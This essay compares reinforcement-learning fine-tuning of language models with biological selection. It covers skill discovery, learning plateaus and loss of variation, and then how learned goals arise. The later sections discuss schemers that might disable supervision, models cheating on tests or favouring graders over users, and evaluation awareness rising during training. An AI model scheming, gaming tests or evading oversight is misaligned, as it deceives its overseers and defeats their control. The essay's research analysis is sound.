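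This account assumes that the model can already put the steps together. Lifan Yuan and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result in tension with theirs, from an experiment on chains of calculations in which each part depends on the result of the part before. Reinforcement learning taught the model to solve chains of three to five parts when its supervised training had included some two-part chains. When the supervised training had included only separate parts, the same reinforcement learning brought no improvement, although the model could do each part.

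Other experiments disagree about whether models can combine skills learned separately. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often exceeded 69 percent accuracy on each of two mathematical skills but still failed at problems that required both. Sun and colleagues found much better results in programming. They trained a model to write simulations of bouncing balls, with separate training problems for features such as gravity and moving containers. The model then solved 60 to 70 percent of problems that combined these features in ways it had not seen, compared with almost none before training. They suggest that programs are easier to combine because a programmer can join two pieces of code, whereas a mathematical problem may need a new idea to connect two methods.

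Training problems can also require a model to combine skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs with reinforcement learning reached 69.39 percent accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 40.27 percent after reinforcement learning on the original problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but training on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

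In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied the order in which skill combinations appear. In the number puzzle Countdown, a solution is a tree of smaller calculations. Their models learned to solve puzzles with more numbers than in training, including some whose trees had shapes not seen in training. The models mastered shallow trees, which split the work evenly between two branches, before deep and lopsided ones. For such models, a list of the base model's skills would be an incomplete guide to what training can produce, because they learn some combinations much more easily than others.

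### A skill that no survey had found

The strongest evidence against a fixed boundary comes from DELTA, a set of programming tasks built by Sun and colleagues. One group of tasks is based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues invented a programming language for the game, so no model could have seen a program in it during pretraining. In the version they studied most, the program has to accept a robot only if its tape contains a certain sequence of colours, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

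A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, already trained as an assistant, solved none of these problems in 128 attempts. The researchers tried three ways of training it:

- A reward of 1 for a program that passes every test and 0 for any other produced no progress.
- A reward equal to the share of tests passed helped at first, but progress stopped after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01 percent of programs fully correct.
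- Partial credit as a warm-up, followed by the all-or-nothing reward, worked. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1 percent of programs were fully correct, and then the success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100 percent.

The trained model also solved nearly all of the 100 test problems. Sun and colleagues saw a similar plateau and jump with a 14-billion-parameter model from another family and with another type of Manufactoria problem. But success on a harder type of problem stayed at zero even with the warm-up.

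The model may have been able to write correct programs at the start, despite its score of zero. If it failed 128 times on each of the 100 test problems, its average success rate was probably below 3/12,800, or about 1 in 4,300. But training failed with the all-or-nothing reward, which suggests that correct programs were at first too rare for training to use. Partial credit changed the model until they were common enough.

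What followed depended on shared parameters. The 345,600 rollouts covered 742 training problems, or about 466 attempts per problem. If 1 program in 10,000 had been correct throughout training, only about 5 percent of the problems would have been solved even once. A table with a separate row for each problem would have left the other 95 percent unsolved. Because the network's parameters were shared, each success also changed its answers to other problems of the same type, including the test problems, which never appeared in training.

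Sun and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can discover procedures that the original model could not carry out. Their experiment does show that training can produce a skill that a survey of ordinary size would miss, but they did not test whether the skill came from a new internal computation or a new combination of old ones.

### Why progress can stall and then jump

A sudden rise looks like the moment of a discovery, but the table model can produce one without any. Suppose a model has one correct response, with probability p, and one wrong response. Under the ordinary policy gradient, the logit of the correct response rises at the rate p(1 − p) and the other falls at the same rate. The probability p therefore grows at the rate

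2p²(1 − p)²

When p is small, this is about 2p², so a response ten times as common grows a hundred times as fast. At these rates, going from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 takes about 90 times as long as going from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2. On a graph, the success rate looks flat for nearly all of training. A replicator update with constant fitness would produce a more gradual rise, because a rare response would multiply as fast as a more common one.

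The jump in DELTA is therefore weak evidence that something new appeared at that moment. The correct response may have been growing more likely throughout the plateau. But a table model can't explain where the response came from or how success spread between problems.

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* that a mixture of easy and hard problems can also cause plateaus. They study a small transformer, the type of network used in most language models, that has to learn the right order in which to apply a series of operations. It can already perform each operation perfectly, and it earns a reward only if the final result is correct. The policy gradient succeeds on short problems, but beyond a certain length the initial gradient is so weak that the model learns almost nothing if it trains on long problems alone.

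A mixture solves this if the lengths increase gradually. Suppose training on short problems has raised the success rate of each step to 0.9. The model then solves about 35 percent of 10-step problems, which is enough to learn from, but only about 3 in 100,000 of the 100-step problems. If the mixture jumps from 5 steps to 100, the model must become almost perfect at each step before the long problems give a useful signal. At a success rate of 0.99 per step, it solves 37 percent of the 100-step problems, but it also solves 95 percent of the 5-step ones, so the short problems teach it little.

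Huang and colleagues' theorem has the same structure. If neighbouring lengths differ by a moderate factor, each length prepares the model for the next and progress is steady. If the gaps are large, progress stops for long periods and then resumes abruptly. They found a similar pattern when they trained models to multiply numbers of different lengths. Since the transformer in the theorem starts with every basic operation, the result explains how training reaches new combinations but not how a model might acquire a new operation.

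The table model and the theorem both imply that a short trial run can be misleading. Someone who stopped the DELTA run after 400 steps would have concluded that the model could not learn the task.

### How this supply differs from mutation

In biology, the number of new mutations of a given kind is the population size times the mutation rate. The expected number of rare successes in training is likewise the number of rollouts times the probability of a success. *BroRL* (2025) proposes sampling more rollouts per problem as an alternative to training for more steps. If each rollout has a 10⁻⁴ probability of success, a group of 16 contains a success 0.16 percent of the time and a group of 500 about 4.9 percent of the time. But the larger group needs about 31 times as many samples, so it does not find more successes per sample.

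The important difference is how selection affects the supply of new variants. A gene that makes a plant oilier does not normally make further mutations for oil more likely. In reinforcement learning, each update changes the model that will generate the next responses. A success makes similar responses more common on the same problem and often on others, so new variants tend to resemble those that earned a reward before. Godfrey-Smith's account of biased variation implies that the source of the variants then explains more of the result, and selection less.

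Sun and colleagues' experiments with curricula, in which a model practises on easier problems before harder ones, show how much this bias matters. The researchers trained two copies of a model on the same basic Manufactoria problems. One copy then practised recognising patterns of colours, while the other practised a task of similar difficulty, treating colours as the digits of a number. Both copies then trained on finding a colour sequence. The copy that had practised with patterns learned to solve nearly all the problems, but the other stopped improving at a low success rate. Both copies came from the same model, so surveying that model could not have revealed which one would succeed.

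The supply of new variants can also run out. Mutation continues to produce new alleles at about the same rate after one allele has taken over a population, but a model rarely produces other kinds of response once one kind has taken over its output. If it gives the same answer with probability 0.999, a group of 16 responses contains no other answer about 98 percent of the time, so a better answer may never come up in training even if one exists.

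Falling entropy gives some warning of this, but the usual measurement, token entropy, can mislead. Wu and colleagues measured the entropy of the next token and of the final answer over 32 attempts. With ProRL, average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 while answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66, so the model's answers varied less even though its wording varied more. A biologist might compare this to a population that keeps variation that doesn't affect survival but loses the variation on which selection could act. Part of the fall in answer entropy is desirable, since a model that has learned the correct answer should give it every time.

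But low entropy explains only part of the loss of solutions. Yue and colleagues made a trained model's output as random as the base model's. The trained model then solved slightly more problems, but still fewer than the base model. Adding randomness after training evidently does not restore the particular responses that training has made rare. Longer training can make the loss worse. In a run by Wu and colleagues on a set of olympiad problems, the number of problems gained fell from 13 at step 30 to 5 at step 300, while the number lost rose from 22 to 61.

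Developers can try to keep successes that might otherwise disappear. Sun and colleagues saved correct programs and added up to three of them to the group when the same problem came up again, much as a breeder stores seed from a good plant. With the stored programs, the model began to improve earlier than it did without them, but its success rate then rose more slowly, probably because the programs came from earlier versions of the model.

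Unlike all of these, partial credit changes which variants count as useful. If three programs pass 2, 5 and 7 of 10 tests, the all-or-nothing reward scores all three equally as failures, while partial credit favours the third. Partly correct programs have the same role as intermediate forms that bring some benefit in the evolution of a complex organ, and both have to lead towards the final form. On the harder Manufactoria problems, the share of tests passed rose a little and then stopped, without a single complete solution.

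### Demonstrations as foreign stock

A breeder whose population lacks a useful allele can cross its animals with others from elsewhere. The equivalent in fine-tuning is to train on responses from a person or a stronger model, including ones the model being trained would never have sampled.

Yue and colleagues compared a Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning with one trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. The imitating model solved more problems than the base model at every number of attempts, whereas the reinforcement learning model fell behind the base model when both were given many attempts. Wu and colleagues made a closer comparison, using the same base model and the same problems. The table gives their results on Minerva.

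| Model | Solved in 256 attempts | Correct on single attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.24% | – |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 66.91% | 36.03% |
| After reinforcement learning | 55.15% | 40.81% |

Supervised fine-tuning added solutions, while reinforcement learning made the model more reliable on single attempts. The two can work together. In the chained calculations in *Select and Improve*, a few outside examples introduced a way of combining steps, and reinforcement learning extended it to longer problems that the examples had not covered.

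Learning from a demonstration differs from crossing in a foreign animal. The animal brings its whole genome, including alleles that the breeder doesn't want, but these come in units that later breeding can separate. A demonstration contains no weights, so training has to change the model's existing weights to make the demonstrated response more probable. Those changes depend on what the model has already learned, so the same demonstration can have different side effects in two models. ProRL's starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so some of what looks like standing variation in that experiment came from another model at an earlier stage.

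### Whether dispositions arise in the same way

The experiments on exploration measure skills, because a program can check whether an answer is correct. Dispositions, such as a tendency to flatter users or to look for ways to avoid supervision, could spread during a long run even if nobody rewards them. If the model mentions its grader in many of its successful responses, the update strengthens the mention along with the solution. Geneticists call a similar effect hitchhiking, in which an allele spreads because it lies close to a favoured one on the same chromosome.

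In principle, a disposition could also emerge when common parts combine. Suppose a model behaves differently during tests only if it recognises the test, considers what the grader wants and acts on that. If each step independently happens 10 percent of the time, the full behaviour occurs in one case in a thousand. If training raises each step to 50 percent, it occurs in one in eight. The example is only an illustration, since none of the experiments on combining skills measured a disposition.

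In a September 2025 study, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, measured how often a model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be undergoing an evaluation. This evaluation awareness rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent during a reinforcement learning run aimed at improving the model's capabilities. The run was not meant to teach the model to recognise tests, so the result is evidence that a disposition can become much more common as a side effect of training for skills.

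We can't tell from the two percentages whether the disposition was new or amplified. The model already mentioned evaluations in one case out of fifty, so selection could have acted on existing variation. The odds of a mention rose about thirteenfold, a small change compared with the rise in DELTA from fewer than 1 correct program in 10,000 to nearly all. But the same increase could have come from a new ability. The early mentions might have been a stock phrase, and the later ones might have come from noticing details that give a test away. Alternatively, the model might have recognised tests equally often throughout and become more likely to mention them.

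To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need to sample the starting model many times in the situations where the trained model recognises a test. If some of those samples contain the same reasons for suspecting a test, amplification becomes the more likely explanation. Researchers could also repeat the run without any rollouts that mention an evaluation. If awareness still rose, the increase would have to come from training on the other responses, not from selection of the excluded rollouts.

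## Which differences change predictions about learned goals

A learned goal is what a trained model's behaviour is organised to bring about, which may differ from what its training rewarded. Researchers can't easily infer a model's goals from its behaviour, because quite different goals can produce the same behaviour throughout training. When one goal clearly earns more reward than the others, selection and gradient descent both tend to favour it. The differences between the two processes matter most when several goals earn the same reward.

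### Goals that earn the same reward

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, applies the logic of selection to goals. Its units are computations inside a model that influence what the model does. Such a computation gains influence when it leads to actions that training rewards. The main example is a coding model whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model. Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of motivation that could earn the maximum:

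- A fitness-seeker pursues reward itself, or something closely tied to gaining influence through training.
- A schemer pursues some long-term end, and earns reward because this keeps it in use until it can act on that end.
- A kludge combines narrower aims, such as passing tests and flattering the reader, that together produce the best-scoring behaviour.

The goal that the developers intended is often not one that earns the most reward. For example, if a test is faulty, a model that aims only to write correct programs earns less reward than one that aims to pass the tests.

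*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up from May 2026, stresses that all three would behave alike in training but could diverge once deployed. A schemer might disable the systems that supervise it, while a kludge might keep behaving much as it did in training. Smaller differences can matter too. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* compares models that seek reward for a whole episode with models that seek it only for the current action. The two typically behave the same and are equally useful, but the second kind may be less likely to try to take power.

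Some tests can separate such goals. In an "honest test", developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker accepts, while a model that aims to stay in use refuses because accepting would expose it. A model with the intended goal also refuses, so developers can't use this test to tell the last two apart.

Mallen and Shlegeris compare their account, in which prior probabilities matter as well as reward, to Bayesian inference. We can illustrate this by applying the formula for the KL-penalised optimum with goals as the variants. Suppose the intended goal has a prior probability of 0.6 and an average reward of 0.9, while two unintended goals have priors of 0.3 and 0.1 and both have an average reward of 1.0. With β = 0.1, the probability of each unintended goal rises by a factor of e, or about 2.7, relative to that of the intended goal. The three probabilities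 become about 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16. With β = 0.02, the factor is about 148, and the probability of the intended goal falls to 1 percent.

In both cases the two unintended goals stay in a ratio of three to one. Stronger selection on reward can remove the intended goal, but it can't favor either of the other two. Mallen and Shlegeris group the other factors that might favor one of them under "implicit priors", including what the model learned from imitating text and how simple or fast each goal is to compute. The way training changes the weights also belongs on this list.

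### What each difference predicts

The table compares the everyday version of the breeding comparison, selection among responses, with training by gradient descent on shared parameters.

| Difference | Selection among responses forecasts | Gradient training forecasts | What would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing: the same weights serve many inputs | A goal changes only on prompts where training rewards responses that express it | Training in one setting also strengthens or weakens goals in others | Testing settings that training left out, before and after |
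| Construction: training can build new computations | The base model already acted on the final goal at times | The goal may need a computation that the base model lacked | Exchanging parts between the base and trained models |
| Self-generated variants: each update changes what the model tries next | A large enough sample from the base model reveals the final goal | The goal depends on which behaviours earned reward early | Training copies of one model on the same tasks in different orders |
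| Directed updates: each weight moves according to its own effect on the loss | Equally rewarded goals keep their relative frequencies | The goal with the stronger internal cue gains more | Separating two cues that always agreed in training |

Emergent misalignment and inoculation prompting both involve changes in behavior on prompts that training never used, so the evidence on parameter sharing already counts against selection among responses. Nobody has yet run the decisive test of construction, which is an exchange of parts. Construction may also matter less for goals than for skills, because a base model has already learned concepts such as reward, revenge and loyalty from text, and training may only have to connect them to action.

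Self-generated variants matter when early training closes off a later possibility. In an example from Mallen and Shlegeris, developers catch a model cheating early on, and the penalties teach it to avoid that kind of cheating, so it never tries a subtler version that would have earned more reward. Suppose the subtle version starts at 1 response in 1,000, and the penalties for the crude version spread through shared weights and reduce it to 1 in 10 million. A run of 345,600 rollouts, as in the DELTA experiment, would have contained about 346 examples at the original rate but would probably contain none at the reduced rate. In a table of responses, penalizing the crude version would not specifically reduce the subtle one. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that if training depends heavily on such accidents, their model won't help much in predicting motivations.

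### Two cues that always agree

The clearest difference over equally rewarded goals comes from a model with two weights. Suppose a coding model has to decide whether to submit a program or keep working on it. It has two internal cues. One is +1 if the program will pass the tests and −1 if it won't. The other is +1 if the program does what the user asked and −1 if it doesn't. The model represents the first cue twice as strongly as the second, so its output is

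output = 2a × (tests cue) + b × (user cue)

where a and b are weights that start at zero. A positive output means that it submits the program. In training, every program either satisfies both cues, in which case the correct output is 1, or neither, in which case it is −1.

With a squared loss, each example changes a twice as much as b, because a change in a has twice the effect on the output. If the step size is 0.1, the first step moves the weights to 0.2 and 0.1, the second moves them to 0.3 and 0.15, and they approach 0.4 and 0.2. The tests cue then contributes 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 to the output and the user cue contributes 0.2. The ratio of the contributions is 4 to 1, although the ratio of the strengths is only 2 to 1, because a cue's strength affects both how fast its weight grows and how much a given weight adds to the output.

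Now the model encounters a program that passes the tests but doesn't do what the user asked. The output is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the model submits it. Its behaviour centres on passing tests, even though no training example favoured passing the tests over doing what the user asked.

Selection among existing variants gives a different result. Suppose 30 percent of a population follows the tests cue and 70 percent follows the user cue. Both groups earn full reward on every training example, so a replicator update multiplies both by the same factor and the proportions stay at 30 and 70. When the cues conflict, 70 percent of the population would follow the user cue. In a finite population, chance would eventually eliminate one group, and the tests group would have a 30 percent chance of surviving. An ordinary policy gradient on a table of policies would favour the more common group even more.

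The selection forecast therefore depends on how often the base model follows each cue when the cues conflict, while the forecast for gradient descent from zero weights depends on how strongly the base model represents each cue. Researchers could measure both before training, choose a pair of cues for which the forecasts disagree, train only on examples where the cues agree, and then test the model on examples where they conflict.

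The forecast for gradient descent also depends on the base model's existing habits, because a real base model doesn't start with zero weights. Suppose the user cue already contributes 0.3 to the output and the tests cue contributes nothing. Training has to supply the remaining 0.7, which it divides in the same 4 to 1 ratio in favour of the tests cue. The tests cue ends at 0.56 and the user cue at 0.44, so training reverses the base model's preference. The user cue would have stayed ahead if it had started above 0.375. Starting at 0.5, for example, it would have ended at 0.6, with the tests cue at 0.4. Surveying the base model's behaviour is therefore informative under gradient descent too, but surveying its internal cues adds information that the behaviour doesn't show.

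A program can learn the wrong goal when cues agree throughout training. Langosco and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a program on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so reaching the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end. This result doesn't distinguish the two forecasts, though, because the researchers didn't first measure how strongly the program represented each cue.

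### The reply from selection with mutation

A defender of the breeding comparison can object that the example is unfair to selection, which had to choose among ready-made followers of each cue while gradient descent could develop new ones. To remove that difference, we can start a population with both weights at zero and let mutations raise them. A mutation that adds 0.1 to a raises the output by 0.2, while one that adds 0.1 to b raises it by 0.1. Early in training, the first mutation has about twice the advantage of the second.

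Pennings calculates that doubling a mutant's advantage from 5 to 10 percent raises its chance of escaping extinction from about 9.5 to 18 percent. If mutations that strengthen the tests cue are as common as those that strengthen the user cue, nearly twice as many of them survive, and each changes the output twice as much. The tests cue therefore again gains almost four times as much as the user cue.

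Preference for the stronger cue distinguishes gradient descent from selection on standing variation, but not from selection with new mutations, which also favours changes of large effect. Someone who treats each individual as a complete set of weights can accept the prediction from gradient descent and still describe training in evolutionary terms.

The remaining difference is drift. If a falls by 0.1 and b rises by 0.2, the output doesn't change on any example where the cues agree. Selection doesn't act on such a change, so random mutations can accumulate in that direction. Two changes of this size would take the weights from 0.4 and 0.2 to 0.2 and 0.6, and the user cue would then win conflicts by 0.6 to 0.4. An evolution strategy would allow the same drift. Gradient descent would not, because every training example changes the two weights in a ratio of 2 to 1. Repeated runs from the same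 base model should therefore produce the same behavior on the conflict cases more often under gradient descent than under random mutation. In a large network, differences in the sampled responses could still send gradient descent runs in different directions.

### Goals that have no effect during training

A model may also have a goal that doesn't affect its behaviour in training, for instance because training never includes the situations in which the model would act on it. Such a goal is neutral under selection because models with and without it earn the same reward. Its frequency changes only by chance or through a link with something that does affect reward.

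Gradient descent can strengthen or weaken a goal that is never used in training if the goal shares weights with behavior that is trained. Suppose a model's output is u × v on the training prompts and u × g in a situation that never occurs in training, where u × g measures the strength of the unused goal. The weights u and v start at 1, g starts at 0.4, and the correct output on the training prompts is 2. Training raises u and v to about 1.41. The gradient for g is zero throughout, but u × g still rises from 0.4 to about 0.57 because u has increased. If the correct output had been 0.25, u would have fallen to 0.5 and u × g to 0.2.

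Training can strengthen or weaken a goal without testing it, as happened to Bob's correct answers in Barzdukas and colleagues' experiment. Breeding also changes traits that are correlated with the selected ones, so unused goals are strictly neutral only if they share nothing with the behaviour that training rewards.

If a goal has its own weights, it may fade. Many developers shrink all the weights slightly at every step to keep them small. If each step removes 0.01 percent, a weight that gets no other updates falls to about 37 percent of its original size after 10,000 steps. Mallen and Shlegeris discuss a related possibility, that a schemer with no reason in training to do anything except earn reward might gradually become a simple reward-seeker because the rest of its motivation goes unused. But a schemer's long-term aims may use the same concepts and planning as its ordinary work, in which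 case training would preserve those parts.

### Whether models come to pursue reward

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, has argued that a trained model does not try to obtain reward. Mallen and Shlegeris use his example of a robot that learns to pick up rubbish. When the robot gets a reward, the update strengthens the computations that led to it, which are about recognising and grabbing rubbish. A computation about reward would gain influence only if it was already active and had contributed to the action. On this view, "training selects for high reward" does not imply that the trained model seeks reward.

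The argument depends on how a gradient update acts on existing computations. In the two-cue model, the reward cue has zero strength in a robot with no concept of reward, so it never gains weight. Selection among finished individuals has no such restriction, because it favours a reward-seeker, if one exists, as much as any other individual that scores equally well.

Unlike a robot that starts without the concept of reward, a language model has been trained on text about rewards, graders and exams before reinforcement learning begins, so the reward cue may have some strength from the start. Shared parameters can then give it an advantage over cues that are individually stronger. Suppose a model trains equally on n tasks. Each task has its own cue with a strength of 1, and all of them share a reward cue with a strength of 0.5. The weight for each task's own cue is updated on only one task in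 n, while the weight for the reward cue is updated on every task. On any given task, the task's own cue then adds 4/n times as much to the output as the reward cue does. With one task, its own cue adds four times as much. With four tasks, the two cues add the same amount, and with ten, the reward cue adds 2.5 times as much as the task's own cue.

Mallen and Shlegeris make this point without the numbers. They expect general motivations to gain from varied training because each new environment strengthens them, while a narrow habit gains only in its own environment. They add that if developers use only a few kinds of reward, a handful of narrow habits may be enough. The same arithmetic applies to good motivations. If "do what the user asked" is a cue in all ten tasks, it too gains from every task, and it gains more than the reward cue if it is stronger. Varied training favours general goals,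 but whether the winning goal is desirable depends on the cues the base model brings and how well each tracks the reward.

### Whether finer control makes goals easier to aim

Yudkowsky and Soares use the differences between gradient descent and evolution to argue that AI goals will be less like ours. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest that humans became honest and friendly partly because the genome had limited space. Our ancestors gained by looking like good friends, and genes that made them real friends were a simple way to do that. A few genes couldn't encode a complete guide to when lying pays. Gradient descent can store a huge number of separate conversational patterns, so it has less need for the simple solution. They add that a model can learn to predict what friendly people say without becoming friendly, just as it can learn to predict what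 drunk people say without getting drunk.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument relies on gradient descent's ability to adjust every weight separately. The experiments on narrow fine-tuning are the best reply to it. In those experiments, the general change was easier to learn than the narrow one, so a network that can store separate patterns won't necessarily learn them. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent has some bias towards simpler solutions. If that bias is strong, training a model to be honest where developers can check should make it more honest where they can't. Sharing parameters makes separate patterns less likely, but it doesn't make the general pattern a good one, and the same experiments show how easily a bad disposition can spread.

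One could test this dispute by training a model for honesty, using only settings where a lie would be discovered, and then measuring whether its honesty changed in other settings. If gradient descent mainly stores separate patterns, its honesty in those other settings should change little.

More hopeful writers see the fine control as an advantage. Gradient descent combines updates from many episodes in one set of weights, whereas a breeder can combine the traits of different animals only through mating. Developers who notice a fault can add training examples that target it, while a breeder may need dozens of generations to remove a similar one, perhaps worsening another trait in the process.

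In the two-cue model, this advantage is large. Suppose the developers add a single conflict case, in which the program passes the tests but fails the user, and label it −1. The trained model's output is 0.6, so the error is large, and one step of the same size as before changes the weights from 0.4 and 0.2 to 0.08 and 0.36. The user cue now has the larger effect in conflicts, 0.36 against 0.16. This change did not require an existing model in which the user cue was stronger.

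Fine control over training helps developers correct a conflict between cues only if they have thought of the conflict and know the right answer. Adding even a billion more examples in which the cues agree doesn't help, because they all push the model in the same direction as the first. Critics of the hopeful view reply that faster feedback doesn't make a crude process precise if nobody can see which goals it has produced.

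A language model, unlike a dog's genome, can represent what people want, and the hopeful reading of dog breeding also relies on this difference. In the two-cue model, this means the intended goal may have a strong internal cue, which gradient descent favours. But the language model can also represent what a grader will approve, and that cue predicts the reward more reliably in training. A strong representation of the intended goal makes training more likely to use that goal, but only where nothing else fits the reward equally well or better.

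In Zack Davis's dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, the pessimist Doomimir cites breeding experiments that went wrong. Selecting for small groups of insects produced insects that ate larvae rather than insects that bred less. Selecting the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop produced aggressive hens that made their neighbours less productive. The optimist, Simplicia, replies that a breeder could have expected such results by thinking carefully about what the selection favoured. She also argues that developers have much better tools than natural selection, which acts only on how well genes spread. Developers can specify billions of inputs with the outputs they expect, and she says this leaves far fewer ways to fit the training data.

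Simplicia's case is strongest for imitation, where the training data cover most of the behaviour that developers care about. It is weaker for reinforcement learning, which scores whole responses, and Doomimir points out that developers apply reinforcement learning after imitation. Simplicia replies that the KL penalty keeps the result near the base model. But the outcome then depends on the base model's existing tendencies, as it does whenever different behaviours score equally.

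Doomimir and Simplicia also disagree about which goals would be good enough, a question that is separate from gradient descent and that no experiment on how models learn could settle. Doomimir supposes that a good future might require 100 bits of precision in an AI's goals. This is a target of one part in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, so a method that supplies a few bits would hardly help. Simplicia doubts that the target is so small.

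### Whether evolution is evidence about AI goals

Quintin Pope rejects the evolutionary evidence altogether in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He points out that natural selection adjusts the genome, and each brain then learns from scratch during its lifetime. He estimates that a brain making two updates a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion updates for each step of natural selection. AI developers instead adjust the weights of the model they will use.

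Pope therefore objects to using contraception as an example of a system that trained in one environment and then behaved differently in another. Ancestral and modern humans are more like two separate training runs, because modern humans learned different values from different experiences. No individual learned values on the savannah and then moved to a modern city. If Pope is right, human behaviour is weak evidence about how one trained model will react to new situations.

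*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that Pope's standard is too strict because it would rule out most historical comparisons. People rarely stop citing a historical case just because they understand its mechanism and the mechanism doesn't carry over exactly. The objection is fair about evidence in general, but Pope's distinction still weakens this particular comparison considerably. The problem that the comparison was meant to illustrate remains, since the two-cue model can learn the wrong goal with only one level of learning and a single training run.

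### Counting the goals that fit

In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith asks which goals training might produce when several would score similarly. One argument is that a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because nearly all of them give it a reason to do well in training. More of the high-reward goals therefore belong to schemers, so training might be expected to produce one. Carlsmith puts more weight on a looser argument that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves serious attention unless something about training rules it out.

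In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. They cite a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Almost all the functions that fit those 992 problems get nearly everything else wrong, yet the network learned to add. In another experiment, researchers searched for and found networks that fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53 percent on new examples, where guessing would give 50 percent. Ordinary training on the same data reached 98.5 percent, so gradient descent evidently does not pick at random from the functions that fit the training data.

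The reply works well against treating all possible goals as equally likely. It is less effective against the looser version, because researchers can detect poor generalisation by testing on new examples, whereas two goals may produce the same behaviour on every test developers can run. The success of networks at addition shows that training is strongly biased toward some solutions, but not that it is biased toward the intended goal.

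The number of cues favoring an action can still matter under gradient descent, but in a different way. Suppose six cues agree throughout training, and then five with a strength of 1 favor one action while the sixth, with a strength of 2, favors another. Each cue's contribution is proportional to the square of its strength, so the five weak cues outweigh the strong one, 5 to 4. An argument about schemers that relied on this would have to count the features the model actually has, weighted by their strength, rather than the long-term goals it could conceivably have.

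Belrose and Pope also question whether a model has one true goal behind its behaviour. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't determine whether a frog aims at flies or at little black dots, since snapping at either fed it equally well. Belrose and Pope reply that talk of goals only describes patterns of behaviour. On their view, training needs to produce good behaviour in the situations a system is likely to meet, which is easier than giving it one true goal.

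The two-cue model supports part of this answer, since it contains only two weights and no separate goal. But those weights determine what the model will do when the cues conflict, before any conflict has occurred, and its behaviour in training doesn't reveal them. If likely situations include conflicts that were absent from training, describing goals as patterns of behaviour doesn't make the task easier.

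*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares offer an extended metaphor instead of a theory that data could refute. An experiment with conflicting cues would at least test the parts of the dispute that concern training, provided the developers had kept the conflicts it uses out of training entirely. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* warns that a model may pass evaluations while keeping bad motives if training improves its results without changing those motives. A developer who trains on every conflict they discover could produce this result, with a model that follows the user in cases that resemble the known conflicts but follows the tests everywhere else.
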